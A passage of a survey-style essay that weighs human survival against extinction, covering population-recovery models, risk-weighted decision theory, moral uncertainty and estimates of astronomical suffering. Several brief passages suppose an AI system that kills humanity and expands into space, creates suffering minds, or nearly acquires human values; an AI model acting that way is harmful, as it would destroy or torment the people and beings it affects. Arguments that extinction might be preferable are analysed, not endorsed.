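The size of the lost future also depends on whether the survivors of a smaller disaster would rebuild. Parfit's claim about the two nuclear wars assumes they would. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept for the sake of argument that value grows with the number of good lives, but question whether the population would recover.

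One way to compare disasters is to divide the percentage of all present and future lives lost by the percentage of present lives lost. Extinction has a ratio of 1, because both figures are 100%. A war that kills half of humanity has a ratio near 0 if the population soon recovers, and a ratio of 1 if the population stays at half the size it would otherwise have had.

This ratio measures cost-effectiveness only if governments behave as Alexandrie and Eden assume. They suppose that policymakers care only about present lives and have already divided their budget so that an extra dollar protects the same number of those lives whichever disaster it helps prevent. A philanthropist who also cares about later lives should then spend her dollar where the damage would last longest relative to its initial size.

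Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have, and Alexandrie and Eden consider three models.

| Model of fertility | What happens after many people die and capital survives |
|---|---|
| Social norms set family size | The population stays proportionally smaller |
| Natural resources limit the population (Malthusian) | Survivors have more resources and more children until the population recovers |
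| Parents weigh children against consumption (Barro-Becker) | The population may recover partly, or shrink further |

The third model, named after the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, has two opposing effects. When workers are scarce, wages rise and people can afford more children. But parents also lose more wages when they take time away from work, which is a reason to have fewer. With the parameter values Alexandrie and Eden choose, the long-run loss is proportionally smaller than the initial loss if fewer than about 13% of people die, and larger if more die. The ratio of long-run to initial loss is highest when about 35% die. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on these figures to show more than that the ratio could be above 1 for some disasters.

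A more general argument concerns disasters that destroy people and capital in the same proportion. If a nuclear war kills 50% of people and destroys 50% of factories, houses and other capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages and wealth per person then stay the same, and in standard economic models people choose to have the same number of children as before. The population therefore remains 50% smaller than it would have been without the war.

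This reasoning reverses Parfit's judgement about his example. Suppose 10¹⁷ people would live in the future if there were peace. A war that permanently reduced the population by 99% would prevent 9.9 × 10¹⁶ of those lives. Killing the remaining 1% would prevent only another 10¹⁵, so the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times the difference between the two wars.

Alexandrie and Eden also describe a way to enlarge the population permanently. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, and giving the person saved an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the population stays larger by the same proportion, and 10²⁴ people will live in the future, every $100 adds 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives. An earlier estimate for spending $100 on biosecurity was 2 × 10⁸ lives. Alexandrie and Eden do not think their estimate is reliable, and use it to illustrate that other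 interventions could rival preventing extinction.

The weak point is how long the gap would last. These models describe families in modern economies, and nobody knows whether they will hold for even a thousand years. Cloning or digital minds could allow the population to grow without anyone choosing to raise more children. If land, energy or some other resource eventually limits the population, a smaller humanity could grow until it reaches the same limit. If a 99% loss lasted 10,000 years and the population then stayed at its former size for the rest of a billion years, the war would prevent only about a thousandth of one percent of future lives, and Parfit's ranking would hold again.

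Settling space would greatly raise the limit, but delay would lower it slightly. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach forever. A war that delayed settlement by 10,000 years would lose about two millionths of the reachable universe, while extinction would lose all of it. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that a resource limit could return, either because people who want large families come to dominate the population or because artificial intelligence makes the economy grow until it runs short of energy or land.

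Preparing for pandemics also complicates their comparison of costs, because it reduces the chance of mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks at once. Nobody can buy protection only against a pandemic that kills exactly 35% of people. This overlap makes preventing extinction harder to separate from preventing smaller disasters, but it does not show that either is the better investment.

### Suffering that lasts longer

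So far, the good and the terrible future have had the same chance of ending, which leaves s unchanged. But s changes if one would last longer than the other.

Suppose a good future faces a 10% risk of extinction each century, while a terrible one becomes locked in and faces only a 1% risk. In Thorstad's model, the good future lasts 9 centuries on average and the terrible one lasts 99. If each terrible century is ten times as bad as a good century is good, s rises from 10 to 110, because the terrible future lasts eleven times as long as the good one.

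In the next table, q is 1%, and the value of survival is in units of the expected value of the good future.

| Chance of ending per century: good future | Chance of ending per century: terrible future | s | Value of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 1% | 110 | −0.11 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1,110 | −10.11 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The break-even ratio is 99, so the difference in persistence is enough to make extinction the better prospect in the second row. Survival becomes more attractive if the good future is more persistent, as in the last row. Pure time preference would remove most of the effect of persistence, since it gives little weight to later centuries. At a rate of 0.1% a year, the terrible future counts for about twice as much as it would with equal persistence, instead of eleven times as much. At 1% a year, it counts for about 1.2 times as much.

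Lock-in can also matter if the future starts well. Suppose that each good century carries a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of entering the locked-in terrible future. The good period then lasts nine centuries on average and has a 10% chance of ending in lock-in rather than extinction, which adds about ten expected centuries of misery. If a century of misery is ten times as bad as a good century is good, the expected misery is about eleven times the expected happiness.

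Suffering can last this long only if the terrible future is safe from reform as well as extinction. If each century has a 1% risk of extinction and a 9% chance that people end the misery, the terrible future lasts nine centuries on average, the same as the good future. Past tyrannies have faced rebellions, foreign rivals and struggles over succession. Suffering that is only a by-product of some industry could also end when a cheaper method appears.

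A single authority that controlled the whole world would face no foreign rivals and could suppress both dangerous technologies and reformers. Thorstad mentions, but does not assess, the idea that artificial intelligence could end the time of perils by giving one entity enough control to manage existential risks. If that entity caused vast suffering, the same control would help the suffering continue. But a benevolent authority could make a good future just as secure, so the claim that misery would last longer requires a reason to expect such control more often in bad futures. One possible reason is that people in a good future might refuse to give anyone so much power, and accept more danger to stay free. However, Aschenbrenner's model suggests that people with good lives would invest heavily in staying alive, because they have the most to lose.

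## Deciding under risk and moral uncertainty

Every calculation so far has used the expected value of survival, but reasonable people often refuse a gamble even when its expected value is higher than the alternative's. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an equal chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has an expected value of 50, but choosing the first seems quite rational.

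### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility theory to allow for such choices. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well:

v₁ + r(p₂)(v₂ − v₁) + r(p₃)(v₃ − v₂) + …

Here v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on are the values of the outcomes from worst to best, and p₂ is the chance of an outcome at least as good as v₂. The risk function r(p) rises from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², possible improvements count for less, so bad outcomes matter more. Sheila's gamble is then worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 species, so she should take the 49.

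In the illustrative case, survival is worth −s + r(1 − q)(1 + s). It is better than extinction only if

s < r(1 − q)/(1 − r(1 − q)).

The table uses risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, with q at 1%.

| Exponent k | Sure number of species worth as much as Sheila's gamble | Break-even ratio | Value of survival if s is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 50 | 99 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 66 | 0.09 |
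| 2 | 25 | 49 | −0.21 |
| 2.58 | 17 | 38 | −0.56 |

If s is 60, survival has a positive expected value, but someone with an exponent of 2 should prefer extinction. The last row is close to the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable. Mogensen reports that she thinks we may care five times as much about the worse half of possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. Within that limit, risk aversion can matter a good deal when s is large. But if s is 10, extinction becomes preferable only at an exponent of about 9.5.

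### Pettigrew's four futures

Pettigrew argues that even moderate risk aversion favours extinction. He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life, so ten billion people living such lives for a billion years would be worth 10¹⁹ years. The table shows what each future contributes to the value of the status quo, first by expected value and then with an exponent of 1.5.

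| Future | Probability | Value | Contribution to expected value | Contribution with exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | About 99% | 10¹¹ | About 10¹¹ | About 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10⁴ | 100 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ | −10¹² | −1.5 × 10¹² |
| Total | | | 9.9 × 10¹³ | −1.1 × 10¹² |

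Pettigrew then compares donations to two imaginary charities. One lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other raises it by the same amount through a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The first donation adds about a billion years of very happy life in expectation, but with an exponent of 1.5, the second donation is better. Mogensen calculates that, in this model, extinction is better than survival at any exponent above about 1.38.

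Risk aversion has such a strong effect here because the long happy future is so unlikely. An exponent of 1.5 multiplies the weight of the miserable future by 1.5 but divides the weight of the happy one by more than 300. If the happy future instead had a probability of 50% and the miserable one 0.5%, still a ratio of 100 to 1, then with the same exponent the happy future would contribute about 47 times as much as the miserable one takes away. Pettigrew's conclusion holds for other chances of extinction and other sizes of donation, but it depends heavily on a very good future being improbable.

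The result also depends on what makes a future good. Pettigrew considers whether art and science might have value beyond the pleasure they bring, with no equally bad counterpart in the miserable future. With an exponent of 1.5, preventing extinction is once again the better choice if these goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. With an exponent of 1.6, even making it 8 times as valuable isn't enough.

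So far, the argument applies only to people who are averse to risk. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide whether to go on or turn back and has no time to consult the others. They all agree on the chances of reaching the summit and of serious injury, and on how good or bad each would be. But three are cautious enough to want to turn back, while five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. He concludes that when our choices might harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even someone neutral about risk should favour extinction.

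Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the utilitarian assumptions behind the argument, and he remains undecided himself.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

The idea that we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk comes from Buchak, who holds that when we don't know someone's attitude, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak uses this approach to argue for giving more weight to the worse possible consequences of climate policy, but still some to the better ones.

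Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a simpler principle explains the climbing example, namely that we shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its cash value, even if we don't know how she feels about risk. Pettigrew has to make an exception for choices that can't harm anyone.

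They also point out that our choices can affect future people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a couple can have a child now, who might be very happy or very unhappy and would grow up cautious. Or they can wait and have a different child, who would certainly be fairly content but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude implies that they should have made the other choice, because the cautious child would favor the safe option and the risk-loving child would favor the gamble.

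In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) argues that if we want to respect people's attitudes to risk, we should apply them to each person's own prospects, not to the total welfare of the population. These approaches can conflict, as in an example from Pettigrew's reply. Asa and Bea can each have 2 units of welfare for certain, or face a gamble in which one of them gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Both are cautious enough to prefer the certain 2. But the gamble always produces a total of 5 rather than 4, so on the total view it is better whatever risk function we use.

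We could instead add up the risk-weighted value of each person's prospects, which would favour the certain 2 for both. But Mogensen argues that this method fails when a person exists in only some outcomes, because she has no level of welfare in the others. The method therefore can't guide choices about humanity's future unless we assign a value to non-existence, as Thomas did when he counted it as zero in measuring harm.

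Pettigrew replied in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we need to justify our attitude to risk to the people affected, but not necessarily the choice itself. He compares this with disagreement about probabilities. If Asa thinks the stock market has a 50% chance of rising and Bea thinks 25%, the total view doesn't tell us which figure to use when we choose on their behalf. We might look for one that we can justify to both. Pettigrew thinks we can treat risk the same way and still judge outcomes by total welfare.

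This makes his position consistent, but it makes respect for other people's attitudes less attractive. Asa and Bea would have little reason to feel respected if we used their caution to evaluate a total they don't care about and then chose the gamble they both oppose. If Mogensen is right, impartial people may use their own attitudes to risk when they judge humanity's future. Those who are cautious enough would still have Pettigrew's reason to prefer extinction, but others would not have to share their caution.

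### Whether extinction is the safe choice

Pettigrew treats extinction as nearly free of risk, although animals or machines might outlast us. Mogensen suggests that survival may seem safer because we know more about our own values than the values of whoever might replace us.

Even if nothing of value remained on Earth, we would still be uncertain about the rest of the universe, and this changes how much risk survival adds. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the rest of the universe has a value of zero, a 20% chance that it contains a vast surplus of happiness, and a 20% chance that it contains an equally large surplus of suffering. With an exponent of 2 and an s of 60, including this background uncertainty changes survival from being worth 0.21 less than extinction to being worth 0.12 more. The break-even ratio rises from 49 to about 69, closer to the 99 under expected value.

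Mogensen uses the same background probabilities in Pettigrew's model, with a surplus of 10²⁵ in either direction. Survival is then better for whole-number exponents up to 21. He calls these assumptions very crude, but the result shows how much the case for extinction depends on ignoring everything humans can't affect. We could apply the risk function only to the difference humanity makes, but that would bring back the objections to judging our choices by the difference we make.

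Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that extinction may not be the best way to avoid a miserable future. We could instead work to prevent permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. If two measures reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes good futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever our attitude to risk. They also think voluntary extinction would fail because too many people would refuse to take part. Violent methods would harm people alive today and could leave the survivors in a worse world, which might make lasting misery more likely.

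They also show that risk aversion can give us a reason not to acquire useful abilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that civilizations on both our planet and a neighbouring one will become utopias worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that both will become dystopias worth −100 each. With an exponent of 2, this gamble is worse than extinction on either planet. Humanity could die out now, or first wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent civilization on the other planet too. Dying out now is worth −2, and waiting is worth −15.5. It seems strange that people who want to avoid the gamble should reject a chance to prevent it elsewhere.

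### Averaging across theories

We may also be unsure which theory of risk is correct. One response is to average the values the theories assign to each option, weighted by our confidence in each theory. Suppose we are equally confident that we should maximise expected value and that we should use r(p) = p². With q at 1%, averaging gives a break-even ratio of about 66. But if the second theory permits caution without requiring it, Mogensen argues that we should maximise expected value, because both theories then allow it.

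We can treat moral theories in the same way if they measure value in the same units. In the earlier example, with good lives at +10 and equally many terrible ones at −100, a critical level of 10 made extinction preferable. Someone who is 50% confident in that theory and 50% confident in the total view should act as though the critical level were 5. With q still at 1%, s is then 21 and survival is better. Extinction becomes preferable only if she is more than about 89% confident in the critical-level theory.

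Uncertainty of this kind generally makes survival look worse than it does on the total view. Mogensen knows of no plausible theory that adds up lives separately and has a negative critical level, so no theory of that type offsets those with a positive one. On the average view, a negative background average can act much like a negative critical level, but that view's units are harder to compare with those of a critical-level theory.

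### Three views and two options

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much can depend on the choice of units. They suppose that we are equally confident in each of three utilitarian views. On the first, value is unbounded in both directions. On the second, it has a ceiling and a floor. On the third, it has the same ceiling but no floor.

| Future | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
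| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Suppose we have to choose between a safety-focused option and an upside-focused one. Suppose also that a near-best future is as good as the best feasible one, and that a dystopia is as bad as the worst feasible one.

| Option | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
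|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

On the unbounded view, the safety-focused option is worth 0.05 and the upside-focused option is worth 0.6. If value has both a ceiling and a floor, they are worth 0.77 and 0.6. With a ceiling and no floor, they are worth 0.77 and −999.3. The averages are therefore

(0.05 + 0.77 + 0.77)/3 = 0.53

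for the safety-focused option and

(0.6 + 0.6 − 999.3)/3 = −333

for the upside-focused one. The view without a floor determines this result almost by itself. Even if we were only 0.02% confident in it and divided the rest equally between the others, the safety-focused option would still win.

### No common scale

These averages assume that the difference in value between the best future and extinction is the same on all three views. The views themselves don't require this. We can multiply all the values on one view by 1,000 without changing how it ranks any options or gambles, just as we can measure a distance in metres instead of kilometres. But this gives that view 1,000 times as much influence on the average.

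If we instead assume that all the views agree on the gap between extinction and the worst future, the upside-focused option does better. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to fixing the scale by the best or worst feasible future, because both depend on how much of the universe we can affect. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that we could affect over a billion times more than they had thought. If we had fixed the scale by the best future, this discovery would have cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of its former level in choices whose effects hadn't changed.

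Another approach, variance normalisation, rescales the views so that the values each assigns are equally spread out. This aims to give every view a similar influence overall, but the result depends on which values we include. Mogensen reports that MacAskill and his co-authors prefer to include only the available options. If those are the safety-focused option, the upside-focused option and extinction, the safety-focused option does best. If we instead include the four futures and treat them as equally likely, the upside-focused option does best. Moorhouse and MacAskill use their own assumptions about which futures are likely, and find the safety-focused option only slightly better than the upside-focused one.

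They also try comparing the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view without a floor both treat each additional bad as equally important, so they plausibly agree on how bad the worst future is. That future is worth −1 on the unbounded view and −10,000 on the other, so we have to multiply every value on the unbounded view by 10,000. The two views with a ceiling plausibly agree about good futures, so their scales can stay as they are. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on each of the others, so the unbounded view largely determines the average.

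The table gives the scores that follow from the two tables above. Extinction scores 0 in every row, but the rows use different units.

| How we fix the scale | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Same gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Same gap between extinction and the worst future | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Same variance across the three options | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Same variance across the four futures | 0.35 | 0.46 |
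| Comparing the views in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

The choice of scale also affects the comparison between survival and extinction. In the earlier example, with q at 1% and one unit of suffering in the terrible future, survival was worth 0.98 on the total view and −0.01 under strict negative utilitarianism. If a unit of suffering is equally bad on both theories, survival is better unless we are about 99% confident in strict negative utilitarianism. If we instead normalise by variance across just these two options, the difference in value between them is the same size on both theories, so the better option is the one favoured by the theory we find more likely.

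Theories that give some kinds of suffering absolute priority are even harder to include. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that assign a single number to every future, and these theories don't do that.

The choice of scale matters even when populations are large. Mogensen discusses an argument by Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord that a critical-level view should dominate our decisions over the average view when the background population is large enough. As that population grows, adding one life matters less and less on the average view, but equally much on a critical-level view. The argument assumes that the exchange rate between the theories doesn't depend on the size of the background population. If we normalise by variance across the available options, the rate does depend on it, and in a choice between two options neither theory can dominate because of its scale.

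### Voting and bargaining

We could avoid needing a common scale by giving each view one vote. The safety-focused option would win two to one, since it is better on both views with a ceiling. But votes don't reflect how much is at stake, so the result would be the same even if the upside-focused option were only slightly worse on those two views and a million times better on the third.

Bargaining takes some account of the stakes. Each view has an imagined representative, and the representatives must agree on an option or accept a fallback. A standard rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, is to choose the option with the largest product of the representatives' gains over the fallback. Multiplying one view's values by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000, so it doesn't affect the choice.

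But the choice depends on the fallback. If the fallback is extinction, the representative of the view without a floor will reject the upside-focused option, and the three will agree on safety. If the fallback is the upside-focused option, the representative of the unbounded view will refuse to give it up. We would need a reason to choose one fallback, just as we needed a reason to choose one scale.

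Bargaining is more useful when a compromise is available. Suppose the upside-focused option's 10% chance of dystopia became a 10% chance of extinction. The new option would be worth 0.7 on all three views. The representatives would choose it with either fallback, and it also scores higher than both original options under every method in the table. The safety-focused option would still win a simple vote against the new one, because it is worth slightly more, 0.77, on two of the three views.

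## How likely survival is to lead to astronomical suffering

Most of the examples so far set q, the chance that survival leads to a future in which misery far outweighs any good, at 1%. That figure was only illustrative, and a better estimate requires asking how such a future could come about.

### Routes to astronomical suffering

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) divides suffering risks by cause. Incidental suffering is a by-product of pursuing some other aim, agential suffering is inflicted on purpose, and natural suffering arises without anyone's involvement.

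Economic activity already causes suffering as a side effect. Slaveholders mostly wanted cheap labour and meat producers want cheap meat, regardless of what their victims feel. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* applies the same reasoning to computer programs with feelings. A civilization spread across many stars would need an enormous amount of computation, and it might force such programs to do the work. Philosophers disagree about whether programs could suffer. If they can, the risk depends largely on how much it would cost to design workers that don't. If it cost little, even slight concern for them would be enough to prevent their suffering.

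Scientific research could also cause astronomical suffering. To predict how aliens might behave, a civilization could simulate the evolution of life in such detail that the simulated animals felt hunger and pain. Researchers might leave the pain in because removing it would make the simulation less accurate.

Humans could also take farmed and wild animals into space. Settlers might bring wildlife to make a planet habitable, or seed lifeless planets so that animals would eventually evolve there. Animals on each planet could then suffer the same predation, disease and starvation as those on Earth. People who value wild nature for its own sake might want to spread it even if doing so brought no economic benefit.

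Many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to deter or reform them. Cruelty is a less common motive than this desire for retribution, but cruel people may be unusually likely to gain power. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research showing that sadism tends to occur together with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation. A dictator with advanced technology could act on either motive on a far larger scale than any past tyrant.

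If only one side in a conflict is compassionate, the other can also threaten to create suffering unless it gets its way, as Althaus and Gloor note in their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Both sides would prefer an agreement to the threat being carried out, but wars still happen even though they too leave both sides worse off. Astronomical suffering could also result if an attempt to give an AI system human values almost succeeds.

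Natural suffering may already exist on other planets. It doesn't count towards q, because it would occur whether or not humanity survived. It affects the value of survival only if our descendants would relieve it or make it worse.

### From suffering risks to q

Some futures with astronomical suffering do not count towards q either, because happiness may still outweigh the suffering. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. This makes q lower than the chance of astronomical suffering, and perhaps much lower.

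Althaus and Gloor argue against a very low estimate because there are many routes to disaster, and humanity would have to avoid them all. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* makes the same argument. If five independent routes each have a 1% chance of leading to a terrible future, the chance that at least one does so is 4.9%, and the break-even ratio is about 19 instead of the 99 for a single route.

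But the routes may not be independent. Factory farming in space, forced digital labour and careless simulations could all result from lasting indifference to minds unlike our own. If all five routes depended on the same failure, the total could be as low as 1%. A long list of routes also doesn't show that the total is large. Twenty routes with a chance of one in a million each add up to at most one in 50,000. The Center for Reducing Suffering accepts that we cannot calculate a precise probability, and claims only that the probability is too high to neglect. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the worst suffering risks are much less likely than human extinction.

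Althaus and Gloor instead discuss the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering, treating extreme happiness and extreme suffering as equally important. They think the ratio is above one and "plausibly quite a bit larger". They report that some prominent effective altruists have privately put it at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor consider that far too high, given how much we don't know about possible sources of suffering.

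Such a ratio is compatible with different values of q. A ratio of 10 implies that q is about 9% if the terrible future would contain as much suffering as the good one would contain happiness, and about 1% if it would contain ten times as much. In both cases, the break-even weight on suffering is 10.

Althaus and Gloor add that the median future is less likely to be positive than the average, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it. Pettigrew's model had the same feature, which is why risk aversion affected it so strongly. In the *Discussion Thread* for a 2025 online debate about existential risk, one participant called the value of a surviving civilization positive, "but not robustly so", without giving a figure for q.

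### More effort towards good than bad

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the most detailed case for optimism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They first imagine that humanity spreads into space much as it is today, along with its animals. For every human now alive, there are about 10,000 vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders. In their model, this future is good if each being's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. With the square root, a brain with a million times as many neurons counts only a thousand times as much, so small wild animals matter far more. Changing any of several other doubtful assumptions could also reverse the result.

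Brauner and Grosse-Holz then compare what future agents will want for others with what we would want after ideal reflection. Future agents could want the same things, the exact opposite or something we don't care about either way. The exact opposite seems unlikely, because there are so many other things to want. An AI system that wanted only paperclips, for example, would have no particular objection to happy lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect agents to devote far more resources to creating happiness than to creating misery.

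Indifferent agents could still cause suffering as a side effect. But minds designed for work would probably produce much less feeling per unit of resources than minds designed to be happy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that energy supports conscious experience, and only a fraction of that experience is intense. A future that deliberately created happiness could therefore contain far more happiness than an indifferent future would contain suffering. This is why Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the expected value of the future is probably positive, even if most possible futures are not good.

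This argument affects s as well as q. Suppose the terrible future would contain only incidental suffering, amounting to a thousandth of the happiness in the good future. If happiness and suffering count equally, s is 0.001, and survival is better unless q exceeds 99.9%. But if someone deliberately created minds to suffer, s could be 1 or more. A single value of q therefore does not distinguish likely futures with limited incidental suffering from unlikely ones with deliberate cruelty.

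Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose, in what they call a wild guess, that future agents will spend 40 times as much on things we would endorse as on things we would oppose. If this spending were the only source of happiness and suffering, and equally efficient at producing both, survival would be better than extinction unless suffering counted more than 40 times as much as happiness.

They put less weight on the idea that our descendants could decide not to settle space if they found it would be bad. In one of their examples, a suffering-focused view and a more balanced view are equally likely to be correct, and good and indifferent agents are equally likely to control the future. On the suffering-focused view, settling space is worth −10 if good agents do it and −100 if indifferent agents do. On the balanced view, it is worth 100 and −5 respectively. The average is −3.75. If good agents chose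 not to settle space whenever the suffering-focused view was correct, the −10 would become 0, but the average would rise only to −1.25, because indifferent agents would still settle space and the −100 would remain.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also count the side effects of trying to prevent extinction. Work on pandemics or nuclear war also prevents smaller catastrophes, which might leave the survivors with worse values and a more reckless race to develop AI. They estimate that preventing these catastrophes adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction itself. Such work may also encourage international cooperation. They conclude that trying to prevent extinction is good in expectation on many consequentialist views, but close to neutral on the most sceptical one they consider.

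### DiGiovanni's critique

Anthony DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that this conclusion depends too much on the total view. On that view, a world of very happy people is worse than some world in which a vast number of people live in torment and an even larger number have lives barely worth living. If we find that unacceptable, we have reason to give suffering more weight, which raises s. His other objections concern what the future is likely to contain.

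He doubts that moral progress will prevent suffering on a large scale. Someone who predicted in 1921 that it would prevent such suffering over the next century would have been badly wrong, because of factory farming. We might find it even harder to sympathise with digital minds than with animals.

Our descendants could also reflect carefully and still cause great suffering. Civilizations that value the spread of life will tend to spread further than those that don't, whatever those lives are like. In response to a related worry that evolution will favour selfishness, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that it will favour patience instead, because patient altruists can gather resources now and do good later. But DiGiovanni points out that a sadist could be patient too.

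Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to cooperate because cooperation usually benefits everyone involved. DiGiovanni answers that rational agents can fail to reach an agreement even when all of them would gain from one. Such failures matter most when agents make threats, because failed bargaining might cause much of the suffering in a conflict.

He also argues that value may be harder to create than disvalue. Many people think a very good world needs several things, such as knowledge, freedom and friendship. A world of mindless pleasure might be only slightly good, but a world of intense pain would be terrible even if it contained nothing else. If a unit of resources creates 20 times as much disvalue when spent on misery as value when spent on good things, the 40-to-1 advantage in spending shrinks to a 2-to-1 advantage in value. The argument is weaker for people who think only pleasure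 and pain matter.

The same 40-to-1 guess is central to a dispute about whether humans might relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a 20% chance that we would discover beings or things there that we care about, and that if we did, a quarter of well-meant spending would go towards reducing what is already bad. They calculate that this would prevent about twice as much disvalue as hostile spending would create, so survival could be good even if only suffering mattered.

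DiGiovanni accepts the other figures but thinks the ratio should be at most 10 to 1, because some attempts to help would create more life and more suffering. At that ratio, survival creates about twice as much disvalue as it prevents. Survival would prevent more than it creates if the ratio were above about 20 to 1, but neither side has evidence precise enough to show whether it is.

DiGiovanni counts helping wild animals on Earth among the strongest reasons to favour human survival on a suffering-focused view, since only humans could deliberately help them. But suppose there is a one in a million chance that humans will spread wildlife to a million similar planets. The expected number of extra planets with wildlife is then one, which would cancel even the benefit of ending all wild-animal suffering on Earth. The same reasoning can favour survival if there is an equally small chance that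 humans would relieve suffering on a million planets that already have animals.

On the side effects of preventing extinction, DiGiovanni replies that people who want more cooperation could promote it directly. He adds that a smaller catastrophe might slightly reduce the chance that humanity develops the technology for astronomical suffering, but he still thinks it may be worth preventing the catastrophes most likely to damage cooperation. He does not recommend trying to cause extinction, which would be uncooperative and could lead to other disasters.

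DiGiovanni's points about side effects are stronger than his case against the 40-to-1 guess. They show how people with ordinary motives could cause vast suffering, but they don't show that large numbers of people would ever want to cause it. So the worst futures could be unlikely even if serious incidental suffering is much more likely.

### What would follow human extinction

The illustrative case gives extinction a value of 0. If other beings or machines would later shape our part of the universe, we have to compare survival with what they would do. Let z be the value of what follows human extinction, compared with an empty universe. Survival is better if

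1 − q − qs > z.

Subtracting z from both sides returns the value of extinction to 0 and lowers the value of every future in which humanity survives by z. If z is negative, those values rise.

Wild animals would remain if a pandemic caused human extinction, but they affect the comparison only if surviving humans would have changed the animals' lives. With q at 1% and s at 10, if the animals' misery is worth −0.1 and surviving humans would end it, survival's advantage over extinction rises from 0.89 to 0.99. If humans would instead double the misery by taking animals to other planets, the advantage falls from 0.89 to 0.79.

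If humans went extinct, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might settle the space that humans would have used. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect our descendants to share more of our values than another species would. People who are pessimistic about a human future should therefore be even more pessimistic about one run by another species, and less attracted to extinction. Optimists may expect that future to be good too, and so think extinction less bad than if no one replaced us.

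Whether survival would lead to more suffering than extinction depends partly on the chance p that another civilization would replace ours. DiGiovanni reports that Brauner and Grosse-Holz put p at 30%. At that chance, if a human future would be bad overall, survival is better than extinction only if the other civilization's future would be more than about 3.3 times as bad (1/0.3). DiGiovanni finds little evidence either way. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and some animals, but they are also more prone to planned aggression than most other primates.

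A later civilization would also reach less of the universe. If one five-billionth of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year, a delay of 500 million years would reduce it by only about a tenth, so the delay matters little for a species that evolves on Earth. It would matter more for aliens who arrived billions of years later.

Extinction by AI is different because the system that killed everyone might expand into space. It could create minds that suffer, as workers or in simulations. It could also prevent suffering by ending wild-animal life on Earth or stopping a crueller civilization from spreading. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that a future based on human values is preferable on nearly all moral views. DiGiovanni tentatively suggests that an AI with other goals would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Both could be right if the AI created far less happiness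 and only slightly less suffering than humans would.

The table compares survival with several alternatives when q is 1%. The probabilities are illustrative, and the AI system's future is worth 0 unless it turns out to be terrible.

| What follows human extinction | Survival's advantage if s is 10 | Survival's advantage if s is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | −1.01 |
| 30% chance of a civilization with the same prospects as ours | 0.62 | −0.71 |
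| 30% chance of a civilization with a 4% chance of a terrible future | 0.72 | 1.10 |
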